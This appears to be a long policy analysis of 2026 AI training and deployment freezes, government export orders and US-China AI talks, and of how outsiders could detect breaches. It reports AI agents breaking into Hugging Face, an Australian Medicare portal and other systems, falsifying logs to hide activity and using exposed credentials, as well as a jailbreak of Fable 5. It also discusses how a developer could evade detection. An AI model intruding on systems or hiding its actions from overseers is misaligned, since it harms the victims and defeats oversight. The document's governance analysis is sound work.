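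Anthropic filed the S-1 on 26 October. In the risk section, it explained that the delay was to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft, as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported. Buyers of the shares can sue over a material falsehood in an S-1 without proving intent to deceive, so Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the delay.

However, this liability is weaker than it sounds, because it exists to compensate investors who lose money through a false statement. If Anthropic had secretly trained on schedule, it would have been further ahead than its investors believed, and they would have struggled to show a loss unless the shares fell when the truth came out. It would be easier to punish a company for hiding a delay. The filing also came five weeks before the essay, so it can't be evidence of the 14-day wait or of anything Anthropic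 does in January.

The reassignment of more than 100 employees is perhaps better evidence, because they would notice if the safety work were a sham. But most of them might not know whether pretraining was really due to start in November.

The S-1 also suggests that Anthropic may have delayed mainly to protect its own property. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic told investors that any pacing beyond embedded evaluators had to be industry-wide, yet the same document disclosed a delay that Anthropic had chosen alone. Protecting its property would explain the difference, because a company with weights worth stealing has reason to secure them before it trains something more valuable, whatever its competitors do. In the November essay, the stated purpose had widened to include alignment.

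Investors didn't treat the delay as costly. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day the essay came out. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close, so the essay may explain little of the rise.

The table sets these cases side by side, as they stood at the start of December 2026.

| Case | What was frozen | What would end it | Who could check | What happened |
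|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4 (proposed) | Six months or more | Nobody | No leading developer joined |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Models with risks above a company's own thresholds | Adequate safeguards | Mainly each company | Policies often narrower than the pledge |
| Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0, February 2026 | Development, if Anthropic leads and the risk is significant | Losing the lead, or lower risk | Anthropic | Replaced a stricter promise |
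| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | General release | Better safeguards | Anyone could see a launch | Held from February to June |
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning; its largest run | Hardened systems; more evidence of alignment | OpenAI | Two weeks; largest run restarted 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Some training of unreleased models | Anthropic's own decision | Anthropic | Several weeks |
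| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Stronger safeguards | OpenAI; METR and Redwood saw parts | Ended 1 October, announced 23 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Planned October release | No public condition | Anyone could see a launch | Shelved |
| Anthropic, November: pretraining | Start of the next large run | Satisfactory progress, January at the earliest | Anthropic; perhaps METR | Still in force |
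| Anthropic, November: internal use | Use of new frontier models to build successors | 14 days after training | Anthropic; perhaps METR | Under trial |
| Anthropic, November: releases | General release of some models | Better detection of misuse | Anyone could see a launch | Still in force |

Requiring inspectors for every freeze seems too strict, because companies did stop for weeks or months with nobody checking. These freezes suited the companies, coming after an embarrassing failure or before a valuable asset became a target. Reciprocity explains very little, since no company made its freeze depend on a rival's. Those who doubt that unverified freezes can hold can point out that Google's launches continued and that Anthropic weakened its promise because others were racing. But no company in the table accepted a long freeze and then cheated on it, so the doubters' main prediction, that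 companies would do this without verification, remains untested.

### OpenAI's evolving limit

On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a shared limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers could raise the limits as safety techniques improved and human abilities grew. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman want the test at the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

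They cite OpenAI's September pause as a reason for such standards. They write that it came "at a real competitive cost" and that the company decided to pause without knowing whether other developers were working to comparable standards. This is an argument for inspectors, made by a company that had just paused without them. It suggests that a lack of information about rivals increases the competitive disadvantage of pausing, though it did not prevent the September pause.

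The main yardstick would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives a whole passage the probability P, and the passage contains N tokens (words or pieces of words), then

perplexity = P^(−1/N).

A model that assigns each correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. A better model assigns those tokens higher probabilities and has a lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would set a minimum allowed perplexity.

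Perplexity is attractive for a freeze because it yields one number, but that number depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. Suppose two models each give a passage the probability 2^−1000. If one splits the passage into 500 tokens and the other into 400, their perplexities are 2^2, or 4, and 2^2.5, or about 5.7. A freeze on models with perplexity below 5 would stop the first and allow the second, though both predict the passage equally well. Developers could avoid this by measuring per character on an agreed text, provided that nobody had trained on it.

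Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that scores are hard to compare between developers and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more capable. OpenAI has published how its scores changed over time, but they come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

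The proposal could become a freeze once its terms are specified. Eight days earlier, Pachocki had suggested limits that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. That has the form of a freeze with a condition for ending it, but he specified neither the first limit nor when it might apply, as Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes. A limit that can rise also needs a rule about who may raise it. If each developer may decide for itself, what happened to Anthropic's definition of ASL-4 could happen to the limit.

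### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had worked out a more complete scheme three years earlier, in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under it, developers first test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development, and the other developers are notified and pause related work. The developers then analyse the danger and take precautions, and they resume only once they reach agreed safety thresholds.

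The holds of 2026 lacked the third step, in which the other companies also stop. When OpenAI stopped in September, it alone was put at a disadvantage. Under the scheme, its competitors would have stopped too, so it would have had less to lose by reporting a dangerous result. A leading company might even welcome a pause that preserved its lead. A company that was catching up would have a reason to avoid a pause, and might choose easier tests or decide that its own work was unrelated.

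Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pause by AI developers. In the first, pausing is voluntary and enforced by public pressure. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under stated conditions. In the third, developers all use the same auditor and agree to pause if any developer's model fails the auditor's tests. In the fourth, the law requires developers to test their models and to pause when they find dangerous capabilities.

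A voluntary freeze comes closest to what happened in 2026, and it has the weakest checks. A shared auditor would help most with suspicion between companies, because it could tell each company whether the others had stopped, without revealing how their models work. A legal requirement could add penalties, but it would bind only companies under one country's jurisdiction.

Alaga and Schuett single out antitrust law as an obstacle. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of agreements to limit output. An agreement to withhold new models can look much like that, even if its purpose is safety. Green and Porter's cartel model is useful for understanding how a freeze might hold, but the cartel it describes would be illegal.

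In 2026, OpenAI asked members of Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown would be legal, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To ‘Pace’ AI Development*, which cites Wired. Congress was considering clearer legal protection for companies that work together on safety and security. Anthropic asked for a mechanism that was "lawful, verifiable, effective".

Antitrust law pushes developers towards pausing alone, which is the kind of freeze that is hardest to check. A company that decides by itself to pause takes little legal risk. The risk grows if it agrees with rivals on when to stop and exchanges information to prove that it has, but these steps would let the companies trust each other. Sharing an auditor doesn't remove the risk, because competitors can collude through a third party. The safest solution would be a law that required the pause or expressly permitted the agreement.

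Some of what an auditor-verified freeze would need already exists. METR has staff inside Anthropic and has reviewed parts of OpenAI's internal system, so it has seen more of both companies than either has seen of the other. But neither company has promised to stop if METR finds a dangerous capability in the other's model.

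## What governments have frozen or agreed not to deploy

Governments can also impose freezes on developers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account of his letter, carried by News Times (2026).

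### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which has fewer, to selected partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then got past Fable's safeguards, known as "jailbreaking" it. They got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

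The two sides disagreed about how much the jailbreak mattered. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks as saying that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

According to Sacks, officials first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also cites a report that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. Anthropic disabled both models within hours of receiving the letter. It still thought the jailbreak was minor, so it almost certainly acted because of the threat of penalties.

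Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but his order covered foreigners from every country, including those living in the United States without permanent residence.

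To reach those people, the department relied on the law on "deemed exports", which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that typing a question into Fable probably doesn't release any technology, because the user never sees the model's weights or code. The department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation. The essay answers that the rules don't count sharing machine-readable code as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the original source code from it.

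A plaintiff took these arguments to court on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. A longer freeze might have depended on the judge's ruling.

### How anyone knew that Anthropic had complied

Inspectors who enforce export controls normally check serial numbers and visit storage sites. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that a model offered over the internet has neither. Users can disguise their location, and an American could ask the model a question and forward the answer abroad.

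A freeze that applies to everyone can be much easier to check than one that applies only to some users. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it went further than the order required and switched both models off for everyone. Any customer could then see that Fable was gone. If Anthropic had tried to exclude only foreigners, the department would have had to examine its user records or take the company's word.

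The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and customers could not see whether those employees had stopped using the models. Neither *Redeploying Fable 5* nor Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions any inspection to check this. Even under a legal order, compliance inside the company may have depended on its fear of being caught, perhaps by one of its own staff.

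The order applied "until further notice", so Lutnick decided when Anthropic had done enough for it to be lifted. On 26 June he let the company give Mythos to more than 100 American institutions, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. He lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable was available again the next day.

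By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards, but it did not check whether Anthropic had obeyed the freeze.

Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) adds that the department may reimpose the controls if the company breaks these commitments. That gives Anthropic a reason to keep them even without inspections.

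### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The government was less strict with OpenAI. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

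OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reports that the plan was to start with 20 partners and that Sam Altman told staff the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI gave a milder account to Fortune (2026), saying that it shared names and the government gave feedback. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

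A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted", and cited President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which bars mandatory federal licensing of AI models. If the official is right, OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on the first day without breaching anything.

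OpenAI went along with the request, though it said publicly that it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default. It had just seen what happened when Anthropic turned down a request, but fear can't be the whole explanation, since Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's suspension. A request that officials might back with an order can evidently delay a release for two weeks. However, nobody had stated a rule, so it would have been hard to say what counted as breaking it.

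### Chinese talks about limiting foreign access

Chinese officials have also discussed limits on release. In July three people familiar with the talks told Reuters that China's Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. Officials also considered making any leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*. They were still discussing the scope of the limits, which might apply only to future models or never take effect. The ministry and the companies didn't comment.

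A limit of this kind would keep Chinese models away from foreigners without slowing their use inside China. Outsiders could easily observe part of it, because Chinese developers often publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and people would notice if they stopped. Americans might mistake that for restraint while the developers were still running their new models at home. Beijing also could not withdraw a model whose weights had already been published, because thousands of people would have copies. By contrast, Anthropic could switch Fable off in an evening because the weights were on servers it controlled.

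### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The understandings between the United States and China concern human control of AI and do not limit its capabilities. In 2024 the two governments agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to War on the Rocks (2026), a defence and foreign policy publication. They went further in September 2026, when President Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House. The American fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for "SI incidents".

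The Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, so an "SI incident" can involve ordinary software as well as superintelligence in OpenAI's or MIRI's sense. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both countries had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese statement, as quoted by War on the Rocks, uses "AI".

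In the passages that War on the Rocks quotes, both governments mention an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The Chinese passage adds that the two governments can jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that AI must stay under human control. The American passage adds the incident channel and a November deadline for the next exchange. Neither passage limits which models a country may build or release. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

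Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November, after returning, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached a further understanding, this time that humans should be involved in military AI decisions generally. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times, relies on his account and quotes no agreed text or Chinese official.

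Bessent described the understanding in two ways that don't quite match. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI shouldn't be autonomous in major military actions. Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Suppose a general orders an attack and a drone then picks its own targets. That would breach the first version but not the second, because a human launched the operation. Without a text that both governments accept, they could honestly disagree about whether anyone had cheated.

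### What could prove a breach of the Shenzhen understanding

The Shenzhen understanding is the closest thing to a deployment freeze between the two countries, although it forbids a way of using AI rather than a level of capability. It is also extremely hard to check. Satellite images can't show whether a drone waits for a person's approval, because that depends on its software. Even if an inspector confirmed that the approval step was in place, an update could remove it overnight.

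Some evidence could still raise suspicion, but the accused government would usually have an answer.

| Evidence | What it suggests | Why it might not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Forces react faster than a person could decide | Software acted alone | A commander may have approved the response in advance |
| Intercepted orders contain no human approval | Software gave the orders | The approval may have gone by another route |
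| A captured weapon can attack without approval | The military built it to act alone | Its owner may never have used that setting in a major operation |
| An officer says that commanders let the software decide | A breach, possibly a deliberate one | The officer may be lying, or one unit may have broken its orders |
| The accused hands over its records | Who approved what, and when | It could have altered the records first |

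The captured weapon shows a second difficulty: the ability to act alone isn't forbidden. Both countries can build fully autonomous systems, test them and keep them ready, so a government that wanted to cheat would have nothing illegal to hide until it cheated.

Even complete and honest records might not be enough, because Bessent didn't say how much involvement a human must have. An officer who approves 200 targets in an hour has 18 seconds for each. The officer is involved, but the software may be making most of the decisions.

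Self-interest could lead both countries to keep to the understanding anyway. War on the Rocks argues that neither country wants an accidental war started by AI, and that China also sees AI as a risk to the security of the regime and the Communist Party. Rulers with that worry have good reason not to let machines decide for them, whatever their rival does. In peacetime, requiring a person's approval puts little burden on an army.

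Waiting for human approval would be riskier in a war, because forces that wait may lose to forces that don't. The understanding could therefore last for years while it mattered little and fail in the first days of a conflict. It could also fail without an announcement. A government that suspected its rival of removing the human approval step could secretly remove its own, and the rival would have just as much trouble proving it.

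### What confidence-building measures can do

A War on the Rocks article written before the Shenzhen meeting classed the September steps as confidence-building measures because they don't restrain AI development and include no verification or enforcement. It said arms control for AI is hard because of the familiar problems of detection and secrecy, and also because great powers will be reluctant to accept limits on a technology whose military value is so uncertain.

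The Biological Weapons Convention also lacks verification, so the lack of it can't be what separates such measures from arms control. A more useful test is whether a government has bound itself to give something up. Neither government did so in September. Shenzhen is harder to classify because, by Bessent's account, the two leaders ruled out a military use of AI, but nothing in that account suggests a binding commitment.

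A channel for discussing incidents could still help a future freeze survive a false alarm. In the earlier example, two rivals who race after any apparent breach had a 51% chance of racing within 35 periods if the chance of a false alarm was 2% in each period. If messages through the channel cleared up half of the false alarms, the chance of a race would fall to about 30%. But a cheater would also claim that a breach was an accident, so the other side needs some way to check the explanation.

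Confidence-building measures also show each side what normal behaviour looks like, so a departure from it can be an early warning. But governments can easily abandon them. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its forces under a European agreement of this kind.

The channel also depends on domestic reporting rules. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. A government can warn its rival about an escaped agent only if it knows about it, and the agents that attacked Hugging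 Face had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

VOA's experts expected the next round of the dialogue around the November summit in Shenzhen and would have considered even a first exchange of information about recent incidents a success. In his remarks after the trip, as reported by Reuters, Bessent didn't say whether the dialogue had met or the incident channel was working.

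## Whether a breach can be seen from outside

Without inspectors, a government or company's chances of detecting a rival's breach depend mostly on what the rival does with the forbidden model. If a freeze bars every use of models above a stated capability level, a developer could break it by selling such a model to the public, giving it to a few customers, using it in-house or handing it to the armed forces.

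### From a public launch to a secret military system

Customers, journalists and rivals would hear of a public launch on the first day. They might then need days or weeks of testing to show that the model exceeds the permitted level. In China the authorities would know too, because developers there must register their models and submit them for testing, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). These rules help the Chinese government police its own companies, but they give the US government little information that it couldn't get from an ordinary customer.

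Limited access is harder to spot, especially when few people know about it. Suppose, for illustration, that each partner has a 2% chance of revealing the access in a given month. A developer with 50 partners would then have a 64% chance of exposure that month, compared with 10% for a developer with five. Partners who benefit from the model have a reason to keep quiet, but a programme as large as the one for Claude Mythos Preview, with more than 50 partner organisations, would probably not stay secret for long.

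Customers can't see when a developer deploys a model internally. The developer's staff know at once, but a rival sees only the results, such as better products or faster releases, which could have innocent explanations. The public learned that Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 because Anthropic disclosed it. A company breaking a freeze would keep quiet, and outsiders might take months to notice or never notice.

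Secret military use is the hardest to see. Fewer people know about it, they risk prison if they talk, and the armed forces have no product to launch. Foreign intelligence services are almost the only outsiders who might find out, and they may get their first good evidence when the military uses the system in a conflict.

### What satellites and power data can show

Large data centres are easy to see from above. Epoch AI tracks them by combining satellite images with building permits and company announcements. The images show the cooling equipment, which indicates roughly how much power the chips inside can use, and the power gives a rough count of the chips. An H100-class chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a site that draws 140 megawatts could hold about 100,000 of them.

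This method also gives early warning, since a site of that size takes many months to build. But it works badly on small sites, because a thousand such chips need only 1.4 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. Scher and Thiergart worry about scattered training runs, which could use sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each.

The more serious problem for a deployment freeze is that nobody can tell from above which model is running, because approved and forbidden models can run on the same chips. Power data might show that a site is busy, but Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell from power use what the chips are doing if a state was trying to hide it. Fifty chips running a forbidden model for a research team would draw about 70 kilowatts, less than a large supermarket.

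### Testing whether a service has changed its model

A developer could also break a freeze in public view by offering a forbidden model under the name of an approved one. Outsiders can test for this without the company's help. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it gives a range of answers to the same question, and another model will usually give a different range. The tester asks the same questions many times before and after the suspected change and compares the answers.

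Suppose a model gives a certain answer 60% of the time in the first round and 66% in the second. With 100 questions in each round, a gap that large would appear by chance more than a third of the time, so it is little evidence that the model has changed. With 1,000, the chance falls below 1%. A tester can ask that many questions and repeat the test every week.

But the test shows only that something has changed. A company might have rewritten the model's standing instructions, added a safety filter or moved to different chips, all of which a freeze might allow. A company that recognised the tester could also keep sending the tester's queries to the old model. And the method doesn't work on models that outsiders can't query, including those used only internally or by the military.

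If a company uses a model only internally, outsiders can learn about it only from what the company produces with it. When the company publishes a result that no released model could have helped with, rivals may guess that it has a better one. This evidence is weak because a company that is cheating chooses which results to publish. A company that wants money or prestige has to show results, but one that uses a forbidden model to speed up its own research can withhold them until it is far ahead.

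### Employees and spies

Outsiders are most likely to learn of internal deployment from employees, who can identify the model and say who is using it. Whether employees speak depends partly on the law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the authorities. Breaking a voluntary freeze may be neither. An employee who reported such a breach might have no legal protection, and the company might be able to sue them for violating a confidentiality agreement.

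A company could close much of this gap itself. SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so if a company wrote its freeze into its framework, breaking the freeze should count as a violation that staff can report. Breaking a promise made only in a chief executive's essay probably doesn't count as one.

Protection of this kind does not extend to employees in China. Chinese officials have discussed making leaks of AI technology a national security offence, and a Chinese engineer who exposed a secret deployment to foreigners would take a great risk. If a freeze relied on employees to reveal breaches, those by American developers would therefore be much more likely to come to light than those by Chinese developers, which is a poor basis for reciprocity.

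Intelligence services reach further, since they can recruit an insider or intercept a company's messages in any country. In principle they could discover any of the four breaches. But nobody outside the services knows how often they succeed, so neither a cheater nor a worried rival can quantify the chance of detection. If a service finds evidence of a breach, its government may keep quiet to protect the source.

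### How long the incidents of 2026 stayed hidden

The 2026 cases in which AI agents entered other organisations' computer systems without permission give a rough idea of the delays. The agents' developers hadn't intended the intrusions, and in most cases outsiders depended on the developers to find out about them.

| Event | Discovery | Disclosure and discloser | Time from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
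| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face's systems, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI recognises its own agents on 20 July | Hugging Face reports the attack on 16 July; OpenAI reports its role on 21 July | 5 days for the attack, 10 for OpenAI's role |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare statistics portal, 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | OpenAI emails the agency on 10 September; Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public on 23 September | 84 days to the government, 97 to the public |
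| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems, from April | By 30 July | Anthropic, 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public within days. But its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company didn't know which model was behind the attack. For a freeze, identifying the model matters more than detecting the attack, because a victim can't accuse anyone of breaking the agreement without knowing who was responsible.

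The answer came from OpenAI, which, according to its technical report on the incident, noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Even after both companies had spoken publicly about the incident, outsiders lacked basic facts. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) noted that neither had disclosed the exact date of the attack.

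OpenAI had been slow to understand what it was seeing. One of its teams had observed an agent with forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call investigated and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over part of an internal system. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests two days later, before the attack. The company now accepts that it could have acted sooner on some of these signs. A rival watching from outside is unlikely to do better, since even people with full access to the records can misread them.

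The Medicare case is more worrying because the victim didn't notice the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it. OpenAI found it only by reviewing billions of past agent runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, drawing on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, shows that the company had a record of the incident by 12 August but took another 29 days to send a warning.

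It sent that warning to an address meant for security tips from the public, where staff read it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about it about a week after that. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could fail in the same way unless both governments decide in advance who reads the messages and whom that person must alert, at any hour.

There is less evidence on Google's Gemini. The Ukrainian site bzh.life reports that a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a security test in May 2026. Confirmation came roughly four months later, around 19 September. The site calls it the first known case of its kind, though Anthropic's earliest cases were in April.

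These delays matter because they are about as long as the leads that developers compete for. If American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, a rival that learned of a breach after 84 days might already have fallen behind.

### Why these delays are a weak guide

All of these cases were accidents. A developer that wanted to hide a forbidden model would keep it away from other people's computers, so no victim would raise the alarm. It also wouldn't search its own records and report what it found. A deliberate breach of a freeze on internal deployment would therefore probably stay hidden for longer than these accidents did.

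However, nobody was looking for a breach in the spring of 2026, whereas rivals in a freeze would be watching each other. The accidents also came largely from cyber evaluations, an unusual kind of work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that these evaluations are especially likely to produce such behaviour because they reward persistence and developers run them thousands of times.

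A worse problem is that the table leaves out cases nobody disclosed. In late July, OpenAI (2026) described "a small number of cases" in which its models had used other people's exposed credentials. By November, a California lawsuit alleged that OpenAI had told the attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. These are the company's own reports of varying kinds, not 80 confirmed attacks, and no court has ruled on the claims.

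California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the true extent of what happened remains unknown because OpenAI hasn't been open about it. OpenAI replies that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" and that every major AI developer has the same problem, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The table covers only a small and probably unrepresentative part of what happened. A typical delay of three months therefore doesn't mean that outsiders have a one-in-three chance of discovering a breach each month, because that estimate leaves out every breach they never discovered.

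Prosecutors can also discover a breach without standing inspectors, because they can demand records that a journalist or rival could never get. Bonta's office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. But prosecutors usually need a reason to start investigating, and they can't subpoena a laboratory in Beijing.

### What evaluators inside a company add

An embedded evaluator can see which model the staff are using, which satellites and outside tests can't show. The evaluator would have fewer powers than AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes for on-site inspectors, who would examine hardware and question employees, but would still have the best available view of internal deployment.

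Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators. But under the White House Accord, which both companies signed with Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, outside auditors need only assess whether safety controls are working, according to Infosecurity Magazine. They could do that on occasional visits.

Anthropic has gone furthest, with six METR employees in place since October. It encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on risk, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because it fears leaks by evaluators who may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share those details when the stakes justify it. Its other arrangements are narrower. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report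 and needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to a Reuters report carried by the broadcaster CNA.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months there studying whether models could secretly work against the company. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training.

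These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for such work and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

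That rule would be especially damaging in a freeze. An outsider most needs to hear from people who know about a breach, but an employee who knew about a forbidden model couldn't tell the assessors in confidence. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. However, thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something. A careful reader could learn a good deal from such a refusal.

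Nobody has yet given these evaluators the job of checking a freeze. For instance, Apollo will study how models behave during internal use, but not whether OpenAI should be using them. If an evaluator came across a forbidden model anyway, it would need permission to tell someone quickly. METR and Redwood finished their pilot review at OpenAI on 11 August and published a summary on 22 October, ten weeks later, which is little better than the delay in the Medicare case. They had agreed that OpenAI could remove sensitive material and that they couldn't independently disclose what it removed, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

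For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tested participating companies' most capable internal models on a schedule that didn't depend on public releases, which is a better way to time checks on a freeze. But METR could disclose only the non-public information that the companies approved, so a freeze would also need a rule that lets evaluators report a suspected breach to the other parties at once.

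In the Medicare case, an evaluator with that right could have cut most of the 29 days between OpenAI's record of the incident and its email. The evaluator might not have shortened the first 55 days at all, because nobody at OpenAI seems to have known there was anything to report until the company searched its old records.

### A better test of detection

Researchers could measure how well outsiders detect breaches by staging some. Several developers would agree to take part. Each month, a referee would decide at random whether each developer gave some of its staff a model that counted as forbidden for the exercise. The model could be harmless. Outside analysts would then use satellite images, product tests and anything else they could lawfully get to say which companies had "cheated" and when.

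The months without a planted breach matter as much as the others, because they show how often the analysts accuse an innocent company. If the analysts caught 12 of 20 planted breaches, their estimated detection rate would be 60%, though with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If they missed 30 planted breaches out of 30, the researchers could be 95% confident that the chance of discovery was below 10% a month, which is too low to deter cheating even in the mildest case of the repeated game.

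In an easier version without planted breaches, analysts could write sealed estimates of when each developer began using its newest unreleased model, and the developers could later open their records to a referee. For example, Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, so analysts who had recorded an estimate in March could have learned how accurate it was.

Neither version would measure leaks well, because staff who know a breach is an exercise have no reason to report it. Auditors could instead collect confirmed violations of a company's own safety rules and count how many an employee had reported to someone outside the company before the auditors found them.

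## What earlier arms and research freezes show about breaches

Staged breaches could measure detection, but they can't show what a government does when it believes a rival has really cheated. The best evidence for that comes from older freezes on weapons and research. Five are especially useful because, in each, outsiders had to judge compliance without inspectors and someone appeared to commit a breach.

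### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

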